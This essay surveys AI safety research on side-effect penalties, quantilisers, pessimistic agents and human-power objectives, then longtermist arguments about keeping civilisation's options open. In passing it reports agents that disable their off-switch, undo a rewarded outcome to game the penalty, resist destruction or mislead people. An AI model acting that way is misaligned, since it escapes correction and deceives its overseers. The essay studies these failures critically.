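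The simplest choice is to set d to 1 whenever the robot can't get back to the baseline. But then breaking one vase costs as much as breaking a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over every state s that the world could be in:

d = (1/|S|) × sum over s of max(R(baseline, s) − R(now, s), 0)

|S| is the number of states. R(x, s) is 1 if the robot can get from x to s and 0 if it can't. (A discounted version gives less credit for states that take longer to reach.)

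Say the robot can stand in five places and the vase is either whole or broken, which makes ten states. If the robot waits, it can still reach all ten. If it breaks the vase, it can reach only the five in which the vase is broken, so d is 0.5. The penalty, βd, is larger than the 0.1 the robot gains by breaking the vase whenever β is above 0.2.

The penalty grows with each vase the robot breaks, but by less each time. In a room with ten vases, breaking the first puts half of all states out of reach, the second a further quarter, and the last only about a thousandth. A robot that has already done a lot of damage therefore has little reason to stop.

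Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, measure the ability to pursue goals instead of the ability to reach states. The designers give the agent some auxiliary goals, which can be random. Attainable utility preservation (AUP) then sets

total reward = R(s, a) − λ × [sum of |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|] / [sum of Qᵢ(s, ∅)]

R(s, a) is the task reward for taking action a in state s. Qᵢ(s, a) is the most reward the agent could then get by pursuing auxiliary goal i. ∅ means doing nothing for one step, and λ is the weight of the penalty.

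Suppose the robot has three random auxiliary goals, for which it could earn 10, 8 and 6 after waiting a step. The first happens to give more reward when the vase is whole, so breaking the vase cuts the 10 to 4. That is a change of 6 out of a total of 24, or 0.25, and the robot spares the vase if λ is above 0.4.

The hope is that an agent that can still pursue many random goals can also still pursue the right one, once its designers work out what it is. This is plausible because goals have a lot in common. Spilt paint, for example, interferes with every goal that needs a clean floor. In one test by Turner and his co-authors, five random goals were enough.

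AUP penalises gains in ability as well as losses, because an agent that disables its off-switch becomes better able to pursue almost any goal. A penalty on losses alone would not cover this, whereas AUP discourages it and other ways of gaining POWER.

### What should the agent be compared with?

The choice of baseline matters as much as the measure. If the baseline is the agent's starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent changes it did not cause. Krakovna and colleagues tested this in a gridworld, a small simulated world made of squares, where a dish of sushi travels along a belt towards a hungry customer. The customer eating the sushi is irreversible, so with this baseline, agents using either measure took the sushi off the belt.

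A different baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. This removes the reason to interfere but can give the agent a reason to undo what it was rewarded for. In a second test, the agent earned its reward by taking a vase off a conveyor belt before it broke. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counted as a deviation from the baseline for as long as it stayed intact. Under several versions of the penalty, the agent took the vase off the belt, collected the reward and put the vase back.

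Comparing each action with doing nothing for just that step avoids both problems, because the agent is penalised for each change only once. With this baseline, agents using either relative reachability or the AUP measure passed these tests and a third, in which they had to avoid pushing a box into a corner.

Turner and his co-authors ran five similar tests. Their version of relative reachability used the baseline in which the agent never acts.

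| What the agent should avoid | No penalty | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | fails | passes | passes |
| Bumping into a person | fails | passes | passes |
| Disabling its off-switch | fails | fails | passes |
| Rescuing a vase, then putting it back | passes | fails | passes |
| Blocking a pallet on its way to a person | passes | passes | passes |

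The AUP agent in the table had a perfect model of its world and looked nine steps ahead. A version without such a model failed the off-switch test, because it compared only one step at a time and missed most of the effect of staying switched on. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and penalised gains.

"Doing nothing" can also be a poor standard of comparison. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car on a winding road will crash if the system driving it does nothing. Spilling coffee over the seats incurs no penalty because a crash would be worse. Similarly, if a contractor will flood the valley next week unless somebody intervenes, a system that floods it today receives almost no penalty.

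The hardest problem is that people often want irreversible changes. Making an omelette requires breaking eggs, and the penalty doesn't distinguish broken eggs from a broken vase. The method therefore works only if the task reward is larger for wanted changes than for unwanted ones. Suppose breaking the eggs also gives a d of 0.5 and the omelette is worth 1. With any β between 0.2 and 2, the robot makes the omelette and leaves the vase intact. But if the robot were in a hurry and the shortcut were worth 1.5, only a β above 3 would protect the vase, and at that weight the robot would never make the omelette.

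### From gridworlds to SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0* (2019), Wainwright and Eckersley presented a harder test, a game with moving patterns of cells that an agent can easily disturb. They called side effects a large and unsolved problem, and wrote that relative reachability and AUP needed more research before they could be used in such large, changing worlds.

Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, made AUP work there with a single auxiliary goal. They trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into one number, and used that number as the goal. The table compares the resulting agent with one trained by the same algorithm without a penalty.

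| Task | Side effects, as a share of the other agent's | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | higher |
| Build among more fragile patterns | 63% | lower |
| Build while new cells appear at random | 39% | 11% higher |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about equal |

Avoiding damage therefore doesn't always mean doing the task less well, but the results depend on careful tuning. When the researchers raised the weight of the penalty far enough, the agent stopped moving. Based on earlier gridworld tests, they expected an improvement from using four or eight auxiliary goals, but they didn't find it and couldn't explain why. They also tested agents in the same environments they had trained them in, except in one set of runs where every episode used a new environment.

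In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) wrote that he had no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) point out that both penalties measure what the agent can do, not what people can do. That is good enough if people will always act through the agent, but it doesn't protect them if the agent blocks a path that only they would have used.

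### An agent that doesn't know its goal

Turner's thesis also describes side effects as a game in which a person tells the AI its goal only later. Until then, the AI does best by acting well on average across the goals it might receive. The AI therefore has its own reason to keep options open, since it expects to need them. It is in a similar position to the system choosing between two plans without knowing which view of what matters is right.

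The agent has to earn some reward now, learn more about what the reward should be, and stay able to act on what it learns. It can't learn everything before it acts. *Combining reward information from multiple sources* (Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof, 2021) gives the example of a household robot that had to find out how its owners like their walls painted before it would bake a cake.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues studied agents whose sources of information conflict. For example, Alice says she wants avocado toast, but she nearly always eats cake. She may have been trying to impress her friends, or she may want to eat better but give in to temptation. The standard method of combining evidence multiplies the probabilities from both sources. If both sources are confident but disagree, every possible answer comes out as extremely unlikely, and the result is meaningless. They want the agent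 to become less certain in this situation.

The main method simulates how an agent would behave if it followed each of the two sources. It mixes the two kinds of behaviour in random proportions and works out which reward would explain the mixture. Repeating this gives a range of possible rewards. Following any reward in the range is provably no worse, on average, than following the worse of the two sources.

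In a kitchen test, cake and toast both start with dough, while pasta needs the flour itself. One source gives cake a value of 3, toast 0 and pasta 1. The other gives cake 0, toast 3 and pasta 1. If one source is entirely right, the robot should make dough, which it can use for either cake or toast, and then stop until it knows more. The main method produced this behaviour.

But each source could also be wrong about a single dish. Then cake and toast might both be worth nothing, and pasta would be the best dinner. If all four combinations of values for cake and toast are equally likely, there is a one-in-four chance that making dough loses a dinner worth 1. That expected loss of 0.25 is far greater than the loss from a moment's delay, so the robot should leave the flour alone. A variant of the method that allowed for such errors did leave it alone. When designers trust their sources more,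 the robot gets more done but is less able to recover if the sources are wrong.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues also changed the way AUP works. A penalty inside the reward counts against any plan that ends in an irreversible step, so the robot might never start cooking. They subtract the charge only when the robot chooses its next action:

choose a to maximise Q(s, a) − λ × E[max(Qᵣ(s, ∅) − Qᵣ(s, a), 0)]

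Q is the expected value of the action, Qᵣ is its value if r is the true reward, and E is the average over possible rewards. The robot can begin an ambitious plan and pause just before the step that would rule out an option. For the valley, this would mean surveying the site, ordering designs and stopping before the gates close.

The kitchen robot was careful because of this added penalty. The penalty was needed because existing methods for planning with an uncertain reward required too much computation and ignored the loss of options. The test therefore shows which possible rewards a designer should consider, but not that uncertainty alone would make a practical system careful.

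### What happens when the agent becomes certain?

As in the example with two plans, an agent stops protecting options once it is sure of its goal, even if it is wrong. Krasheninnikov and colleagues note that their approach can fail when both sources recommend the same bad behaviour, because the agent then sees no conflict to ask about.

An agent can quickly become too certain of a goal if it wrongly treats a person's answers as independent. Suppose it thinks two goals equally likely and treats each answer as 90% reliable. After three answers in favour of the same goal, it is 99.9% sure if it assumes the answers are independent. If all three came from one misunderstanding, they count as a single answer and it should be only 90% sure. With 10 at stake under either goal, it should then be willing to lose up to 1 by waiting to find out more, but because it is 99.9% sure, it will accept a loss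 of only about 0.01.

In an assistance game, an agent learns a person's goal by interacting with them, and it may lose its reason to leave options open once it is certain of that goal. According to Heitzig and Potham, this approach requires people to have a true goal that the agent can identify, but people's goals change and different goals can explain the same behaviour. They suggest that an agent could both learn and gradually unlearn what people want. It would then never become completely certain, so it would always have some reason to leave options open. Nobody has yet shown how fast it should unlearn.

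### Choosing at random from good ordinary plans

Another approach is to search less hard for the best plan, as the quantiliser does. Jessica Taylor developed it at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, illustrates the problem using the example of a system meant to make money on the stock market, whose goal doesn't include avoiding a crash.

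A quantiliser starts from a distribution P of ordinary actions, such as the plans human engineers would draw up. It ranks them by score, keeps the top fraction q and picks one of these at random, with more common actions more likely to be picked. Turner and Tadepalli define the cut-off as the lowest score that ordinary actions exceed with probability at most q.

No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in ordinary behaviour. So for any kind of harm that is never negative,

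expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm of ordinary behaviour

Suppose engineers would be equally likely to draw up any of 1,000 plans. One would cause 1,000 units of harm and the rest would cause none, but a scoring error gives the harmful plan the highest score. Picking a plan at random gives an expected harm of 1. A maximiser always picks the harmful plan, so its expected harm is 1,000. A quantiliser that picks at random from the top 10% chooses it one time in a hundred, for an expected harm of 10.

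The guarantee holds no matter how wrong the score is. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to taking an apple from a large heap that contains one rotten apple. But it also asks how to estimate the likely error and decide how much risk to accept. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) also leaves open how a quantilising agent could set its own threshold.

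The bound weakens quickly if the system chooses again at every step. With q at 10%, a harmful sequence of three actions can become up to 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 times as likely as in ordinary behaviour. Choosing a whole plan at once avoids this, but the designers then need a realistic distribution of whole plans.

A quantiliser also gives no extra weight to plans that keep options open. It picks from the ordinary plans that score well, so it closes off whatever options those plans close off. If 20% of the plans that engineers draw up for river valleys are large dams, and these score highest, a quantiliser with q at 20% will always choose a dam and flood the valley. That is five times as often as the engineers would, the most the bound allows.

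### Planning for the worst plausible case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, restrain an agent through its beliefs. The agent has many models of how the world might work and a probability for each. It takes the most probable ones until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief, and chooses the policy with the best worst case among them:

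choose π to maximise the minimum over these models of V(π)

V(π) is the expected reward from policy π in a given model. Suppose the valley planner gives 90% probability to a model in which a dam is worth 10, 6% to one in which silt reduces that to 4, and 4% to one in which the dam fails and is worth 0. Leaving the valley alone is worth 3 in all three. If β is 80%, only the first model counts and the planner builds. If β is 95%, the silt model counts too, but the planner still builds because the worst case of 4 is better than 3. If β is 99%, the failure model counts as well, so the worst case is 0 and the planner leaves the valley alone.

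Such an agent would hardly ever try anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor, who can be a person. The agent sometimes lets the mentor act, mainly when it calculates that the mentor might do much better. They prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would, and that the chance that it defers to the mentor falls towards zero.

Their main safety result concerns events that have never happened. For every suitable event, the agent considers a model that matches the real world until the event occurs and then gives no reward ever again. No evidence can count against this model while the event hasn't happened. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent has to consider, so causing the event looks worthless. The chance that the agent ever causes it for the first time is at most

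(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the agent's initial probability for the true model, and c is how probable the gloomy model is in comparison. The designers don't have to describe the event or even think of it, which makes this a rare formal answer to unforeseen contingencies.

The theorem's guarantee requires extreme caution. Even if w is close to 1, say after long observation of the mentor, a gloomy model a million times less probable than the true one requires a β of 99.999999% to keep the chance below 1%. The theorem also treats good and bad novelties alike. An agent this pessimistic would not use a cheap new way of storing wind power unless its mentor did so first. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the calculation is impossible in practice for all but very simple sets of models.

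But the agent doesn't simply copy its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, even though heads earns 1 and tails only 0.5. No matter how pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time.

Marklund and colleagues' 2026 result on harmless starting policies also supports staying close to known behaviour but, like the quantiliser, does not specify how close an optimiser should stay.

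### Making people's choices the goal

Designers could tell the agent to increase what people can do, instead of limiting the agent itself. The early version of this idea used a measure called empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005. Empowerment is the largest amount of information that someone's actions can carry about what happens next. A person who can reliably bring about any of eight outcomes has an empowerment of 3 bits, because 2³ = 8.

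Empowerment counts the outcomes someone can reach, regardless of which ones they are. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it can stay the same when one option replaces another, so a penalty for reducing empowerment would miss some losses. Empowerment also ignores human error, so a machine with a thousand unlabelled buttons would score very well even though its user could easily press the wrong one.

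Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, proposed a measure based on goals. Their 2026 paper derives a revised version from explicit principles. For each goal a person might have, let C be the probability that they would achieve it, reduced for delay and allowing for mistakes. With the settings they favour, a person's power is

I = log₂(sum over possible goals of C²)

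Squaring C gives more weight to outcomes a person can reliably bring about. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has 1 bit of power, while someone who can only choose between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in total, has log₂(4 × ¼) = 0 bits.

The power of a whole group is

P = −log₂(sum over people of 2^(−ξI))

where ξ sets how strongly the formula favours people with little power. The full objective also adds up P over time and over uncertain futures, with extra weight on times and outcomes in which people have little. The agent chooses actions with better results more often, but not always the best one, in case the measure has missed something important.

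The example of the AI-run water authority shows how this differs from POWER. The authority controls two sluice gates, and two towns control one each. The table uses ξ = 1 and assumes that each party's choices leave the other gates as they are.

| | Each town's power | Total for the towns |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 bit | 0 |
| The authority takes over both towns' gates | 0 bits | −1 |
| The authority sets one of its own gates as each town asks | 2 bits | 1 |

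The authority's own power isn't part of the total, so the takeover only makes the total worse. Promising to follow the towns' instructions improves it. Heitzig and Potham similarly expect such an agent to make binding commitments, because people can achieve more when they know how it will respond.

In the paper's one experiment, a robot shared a gridworld with a simulated person who was stuck behind a locked door. In all five training runs, the robot learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way, without knowing where the person wanted to go. This is a good demonstration that an agent can help someone without knowing their goal, but it involved only one simulated person and a world small enough to store in a table.

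The mathematics predicts other helpful behaviour, such as confirming an order before acting on it. If people give the wrong order 10% of the time, and each step of delay reduces the value of the result by 1%, the best policy is to wait for an order and one confirmation. Waiting for the confirmation raises a person's discounted chance of getting what they want from 89% to 96%. Waiting for a second confirmation would lower it slightly.

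### Whose power counts, and how much?

Setting ξ = 1 protects a person's last choice between two outcomes only against a gain by one other person. If two people have 1 bit each, no increase for one makes up for reducing the other to zero. With three such people, taking away one person's last choice raises the total if each of the other two ends up with more than four outcomes to choose from.

Heitzig and Potham's general result is that the protection holds against k other people if k is at most 2^ξ − 1. This requires ξ to be at least about 10 for a town with 1,000 other residents, and about 33 for eight billion people. At 33, the total depends almost entirely on whoever has the least power. How much weight to give the least powerful person is a question about fairness that no calculation can decide.

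Someone also has to decide whom to include in the sum. Each person adds a positive amount inside the logarithm, so every newcomer lowers the total unless they are all-powerful. An agent that could influence the size of the population would therefore have a reason to keep it small. Heitzig and Potham recognise that population ethics and the question of who counts as human are likely to cause difficulties. The sum excludes animals, so the fish in the river matter only if they affect what people can achieve.

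The goal may also conflict with human control. Heitzig and Potham find that their agent would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it, because its destruction would permanently deprive people of its help. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if that helped them cooperate. Heitzig and Potham say these effects are not clearly undesirable, because they occur only when they increase total human power. That defence is weak because it assumes the measure is right, and people most need to be able to remove a system when its measure is wrong.

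### What does each design need to know about people's values?

All of these methods replace a full description of what people value with something easier to provide.

| Design | What its designers need to know |
|---|---|
| Impact penalty | That doing nothing is an acceptable default, and how valuable a change must be to justify itself |
| Uncertain goal | A range of possible goals that includes the right one, and how people's words and actions bear on it |
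| Quantiliser | What ordinary behaviour looks like, and that it seldom does serious harm |
| Pessimistic agent | A mentor who can be trusted not to cause disasters, and a set of models that includes the true one |
| Human power | Who counts, how to compare one person's choices with another's, and how people behave when they have a given goal |

The quantiliser needs the least information about values because people's ordinary conduct already reflects much of what they care about, but that conduct also reflects their mistakes. If a region has always treated wild valleys as wasted land, both a quantiliser and a pessimistic agent with a local mentor could keep flooding them. An agent with an uncertain goal could do better, but only if its designers had included the possibility that wild valleys matter.

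A measure of human power doesn't rely on past conduct, and it is the only one of these designs directly based on what other people can do. But it assumes that having more choices is what matters. A dam might give every household several new uses for cheap electricity and take away only the chance to walk in a wild valley. The formula would count that as an improvement, even if most households would rather have kept the valley.

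Some researchers already combine these designs. Krasheninnikov and colleagues apply an impact penalty to an uncertain goal, and Heitzig and Potham limit how hard their agent optimises. Combining designs helps most when their assumptions fail in different circumstances. But the assumptions are likely to fail together when a decision has no precedent, because there is then no ordinary behaviour to sample from, no mentor with relevant experience and little reason to think that anyone's list of possible goals is complete.

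## Should a civilisation keep its long-term options open?

A civilisation may face some decisions that have no precedent, such as how to divide up other star systems or whether to create minds more capable than human ones. Several philosophers argue that people should postpone such decisions where they can, and meanwhile try to get into a position to make them well.

### A good place to decide from

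Nick Bostrom made an early version of this argument in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). He defined an existential risk as one that threatens to end intelligent life from Earth too soon, or to permanently destroy most of its potential. Bostrom pointed out that present ideas about what makes a future good may be deeply confused. If so, preserving and, if possible, improving people's ability to recognise what is good and act on it has great value. An existential catastrophe would end that ability, so people have a reason to prevent one under most of the values they might later adopt.

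In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from existential risk, then take time for a "long reflection" in which people debate what the best future would be, and only afterwards build it. Safety comes first because reflection takes time. If civilisation has a 0.1% chance of destroying itself each year, it has a 90% chance of surviving a century of debate but only a 37% chance of surviving a thousand years. Cutting the yearly risk to 0.01% raises the chance of surviving a thousand years to 90%.

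William MacAskill, who promoted the long reflection with Ord, now treats it as one version of a broader aim, which he calls viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines this as a stage at which society is already heading for one of the best futures it could reach, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. People can often recognise a good intermediate position without knowing their final destination. For example, a teenager with no career in mind still benefits from a good education, and lost hikers benefit from climbing to where they can see their surroundings.

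MacAskill offers this as an alternative to two approaches. Utopian planners design an ideal society and aim straight for it, but many past utopias look horrifying to later readers, and today's would probably look just as bad to people who understood more. "Protopians" avoid this mistake by fixing the most urgent problem and then the next. MacAskill thinks their approach works poorly when many huge problems arrive at once and people have to choose between priorities, such as speeding up AI to cure diseases or slowing it down to gain time for wiser decisions.

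To describe what viatopia would contain, MacAskill borrows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "primary goods", things like health and freedom of thought that people want whatever else they want. A society's equivalents might include wealth, scientific knowledge, a low risk of catastrophe and the ability to avoid war. But a society could use its wealth and knowledge to make a terrible plan permanent, so he adds conditions about how the society makes decisions. A wide range of futures should remain possible, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should tend to win over time. He calls the list provisional. The condition about arguments is the hardest to check, because people who disagree about values will often disagree about which arguments are better.

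### Is survival enough?

Bostrom also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people who want to do good impartially should maximise the chance of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) argue that this rule leaves out too much.

They split the effect of an action into two parts. Let P be the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K the average value of the future if people do avoid it. With the subscript 0 for the status quo and 1 for the action,

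gain = (P₁ − P₀) × K₀ + P₁ × (K₁ − K₀)

The first part comes from making a catastrophe less likely, and the second from making the surviving future better or worse.

In their main example, small terrorist groups with advanced bioweapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove that risk but make life permanently more authoritarian and less varied, which would lower the value of the future by 5%. With K₀ set to 1, removing the risk contributes 0.01 and the less valuable future contributes −0.05. The world government therefore does more harm than good, but following Maxipok would still mean choosing it. If the chance of extinction were above 5%, the world government would be the better choice.

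Maxipok would still be a good guide if every likely future were either almost worthless or almost as good as possible. MacAskill and Assadi consider three reasons to expect this and find none of them convincing. One is that any reasonably good civilisation would eventually work out what is best and do it. But a ruler who learned what was right might not care, or might avoid hearing arguments that could change his mind. Another is that there may be a limit to how good a future can be, which most surviving civilisations might come close to. But suffering doesn't seem to have a similar limit, so some futures could still be far worse than others.

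The remaining reason is that the best use of resources might be a thousand times better than ordinary uses, which would then be worth almost nothing by comparison. MacAskill and Assadi are undecided about this, but they point out that groups with different values may divide space between them. If the group that put its share to the best use held 30% of space, the future would have roughly 30% of its possible value, which is far from both extremes.

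A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the article, objects that most lock-ins with predictable long-term effects would destroy more than nine tenths of the future's value. They would then be existential catastrophes, and Maxipok would already require preventing them. This may rescue the rule, but only if people who follow it work on bad institutions and values as well as on extinction, which is most of what MacAskill and Assadi want.

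In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) illustrates the stakes with figures close to his own views. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and a surviving future will be 10% as good as it could be. Removing every risk to survival would add 20% × 10% = 2% of the best future's value. Making the surviving future as good as possible would add 80% × 90% = 72%, or 36 times as much. These figures measure only the room for improvement, and MacAskill regards doubts about how much of it anyone could achieve as the strongest argument against his position.

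### What could people do now?

In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill suggests four kinds of measures for keeping options open. He hasn't examined them deeply, and expects many of his ideas to turn out misguided or even harmful.

One way for a civilisation to keep its long-term options open is to stop anyone from using AI to seize power or hold it permanently. Rulers have always needed soldiers and officials, who can refuse to cooperate, but AI systems loyal to a single leader could replace them. Developers could train AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and test them for hidden loyalties. Governments could buy military AI from several suppliers.

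Whole countries could also become too powerful. In an interview with Wiblin recorded in February 2026, MacAskill argued that any single democracy might become authoritarian, but that the members of a coalition are unlikely to all do so. If each of five members had a 20% chance of becoming authoritarian, independently of the others, the chance that at least three did would be about 6%. The real figure would be higher, because the same technology would put all five under pressure at once.

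Governments could also delay the large-scale use of space. The Sun gives off about a billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a country or company that harnessed that energy first could outgrow its rivals without fighting them. In other star systems, the first claims might last indefinitely. MacAskill suggests agreements that take effect only if conditions change, for example if the space economy reaches 1% of the size of the Earth's. Such an agreement should be easier to reach while nobody expects to lose from it. But governments seem to consider rapid expansion into space too unlikely to discuss seriously.

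New laws and institutions could expire on a set date unless someone renews them. Thomas Jefferson argued that every constitution and law should expire after 19 years, because the earth belongs to the living. A more recent precedent is Intelsat, an international project to build the first global network of communications satellites. Its members began with interim agreements, started to negotiate definitive ones after five years, and brought those into force four years later. Starting with interim agreements helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. MacAskill thinks this approach suits decisions that people don't yet know how to make, such as which rights to give AI systems.

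MacAskill's last suggestion is to slow down an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that many pivotal decisions have to be made at the same time. A country with a long lead could slow down without losing it, or several countries could develop the most advanced systems together. Either plan could create a single very powerful organisation and so make autocracy more likely. He therefore prefers versions in which several companies or several democracies share control.

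### Brakes for AI

Anthropic has a related aim for its Claude models, which it trains on *Claude's Constitution* (2026), a document describing the values it wants them to have. In it, Askell and Carlsmith write that humanity doesn't need to get everything about the transition to powerful AI right, but does need to avoid "irrecoverable mistakes". Training is imperfect, so a model could have harmful values without realising it. They therefore ask Claude not to undermine appropriate human oversight, even when Claude is confident in its own reasoning.

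If the models comply, people can still correct or stop a model that has turned out badly. But this is a statement of intent, and according to the document, Claude's behaviour may not always match it. Compliance also preserves the options of whoever oversees the models, so its value to everyone else depends on who that is.

Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but was writing in his own name, argues for "building the brakes" in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026). He means that governments and companies should become able to slow AI development across the whole field if the evidence shows that safety requires it. Having that ability doesn't commit anyone to using it, so the case for building it is stronger than the case for an immediate pause.

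Carlsmith shows that countries racing to build AI aren't necessarily in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by racing whatever the other does. Suppose the chance of extinction is 50% if a country builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. Suppose also that the country values a future under its own leadership at 100, one under its rival's at 40, a shared one at 70 and extinction at 0. If the rival rushes, rushing and winning is worth 50, while holding back is worth only 16. If the rival holds back, rushing is still worth 50, but holding back is worth 63. Each country therefore prefers to hold back if it trusts the other to do the same. The argument fails if one government thinks the danger is imaginary, because rushing then looks worth nearly 100 to that government.

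Countries would also find it hard to enforce an agreement for long. Inspectors can find large data centres much more easily than research on better algorithms. Carlsmith cites an estimate by Ho and colleagues that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Carlsmith thinks that a pause of a few years may well be possible, but that one lasting decades would be much harder to sustain.

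Restraint can also close off options. An international body that had to detect every secret project might need frightening surveillance powers, and countries might merge their AI projects into one. A policy meant to prevent one irreversible mistake could then lead to another by concentrating power. If democracies slowed down and authoritarian governments didn't, the authoritarian governments could catch up and perhaps gain lasting dominance. Carlsmith still wants people to be able to stop, but accepts that these drawbacks may sometimes outweigh the benefits of restraint even while AI remains seriously dangerous.

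### Will later decision-makers use their options well?

An open option is valuable only if someone makes good use of it. Suppose a civilisation can commit now to a modest plan worth 40, or it can stay open. If it stays open, later decision-makers will get 100 if they choose well and 10 if they choose badly. When p is their chance of choosing well, staying open is worth

100p + 10(1 − p) = 10 + 90p

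This is more than 40 only if p is above 1/3. Staying open is worth 55 if p is 50%, and 28 if p is 20%.

Critics argue that later decision-makers are least likely to choose well in the cases that matter most. A forum post, *The option value argument doesn’t work when it’s most needed*, collects several versions of this objection, mainly about extinction. People who are unsure whether humanity's future will be good or bad sometimes favour survival because later generations can still choose extinction, but nobody can reverse it. Critics reply that a future full of suffering would probably be run by cruel or indifferent agents, who are unlikely to make that choice.

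For example, suppose the future is equally likely to be worth 100 or −100, and that ending a bad one brings its value to 0. If leaders always ended a bad future, survival would be worth 50 on average. Now suppose that 90% of good futures have leaders who would be willing to stop if things were going badly, but only 10% of bad futures do. Survival is then worth only 50 − 45 = 5, because 90% of bad futures continue. Half of all futures have willing leaders, but applying that average to bad futures would give 50 − 25 = 25, which is too high because 90% of those leaders are in good futures, where they aren't needed.

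The post quotes Lukas Gloor, who expects most future suffering to come from events that unexpectedly pass a point of no return, and much less from deliberate choices after years of reflection. It also quotes Anthony DiGiovanni, who adds that if people settle space before they have reflected enough, the distances between civilisations could make later coordination very hard. MacAskill gives a further reason for doubt, which is that a world that needed saving from extinction is more likely than others to be uncoordinated and badly run, so its later choices may be worse than average.

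Reflection doesn't guarantee good choices either. One commenter on the post imagines AI systems that want to fill the universe with paperclips, but first reflect at length on whether to make them green or blue. That reflection would do little to reassure people who don't want any paperclips. Some people hold values that others find horrifying, and humanity can't trust its later self to share its concerns in the way a single person might.

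These are good reasons not to treat survival as a substitute for making the future better, but as another commenter points out, they are weaker reasons against keeping options open in general. Preventing autocracy and improving public debate should raise the chance that later decision-makers choose well, and in the illustration every ten percentage points of that chance adds 9 to the value of staying open. The post recommends more effort to improve the future that survivors would have, which is also MacAskill's conclusion. It doesn't recommend letting humanity die out.

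An early commitment also depends on the judgement of whoever makes it. Suppose today's leaders would likewise get 100 by choosing well and 10 by choosing badly. Committing is then worth 40 only if they have a one-in-three chance of choosing well. Staying open is better whenever later decision-makers have a higher chance than that. MichaelA sets the same condition for delay in general, which can be better than acting now only if people will know more later or the action itself will become more valuable.

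A civilisation can also give up its worst options and keep the rest. Suppose an early agreement to ban some terrible practices would raise the value of a bad choice from 10 to 30, but would also rule out a few good plans and lower the value of a good choice from 100 to 95. If later decision-makers have a 50% chance of choosing well, staying open is worth 62.5 with the ban and 55 without it. The case for such bans is stronger when people have less trust in later decision-makers.

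Gloor, too, thinks that option value makes preventing extinction considerably, though not overwhelmingly, more important. Later generations will know more, and some discoveries could change people's minds about which risks of suffering are worst. Even after careful reflection, some of these risks may be left to prevent.

### What does waiting cost?

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, argued that every year of delay in settling the universe loses an enormous amount of value, if happy lives that are never lived count as a loss. But never settling it would lose far more. Galaxies last for billions of years. If the opportunity to settle them lasts at least a billion years, 1% of it is at least ten million years. Bostrom therefore concluded that, for a utilitarian, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

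In practice, danger during the delay sets a much shorter limit. Carlsmith uses a rough figure of 0.1% a year for existential risks other than AI, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If safe superintelligence would remove those risks, waiting ten years for it adds about one percentage point of risk, which cancels out the gain.

Delay also looks much more harmful to anyone who gives most weight to the people alive now, about 170,000 of whom die every day. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. In his simplest model, people live another 40 years on average without superintelligence, but 1,400 if it is built and doesn't kill everyone, because medicine then keeps them as healthy as 20-year-olds. Building it immediately therefore increases the average number of years people have left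 as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

This threshold compares building now with never building. If people can also wait for safer methods, they should wait for as long as the danger from AI falls faster than deaths from other causes add up. The table shows the best delay in Bostrom's model for different starting risks. The yearly fall is a share of the remaining risk, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%.

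| Yearly fall in AI risk | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 10% | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |

People with an average of 40 years left to live have a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If the risk from launching AI starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, waiting the first year lowers it by 2 percentage points. But 2.5% of people die in that year, and 80% of them would have benefited from a successful launch, so waiting also loses 2 points. People therefore have little reason to wait for long.

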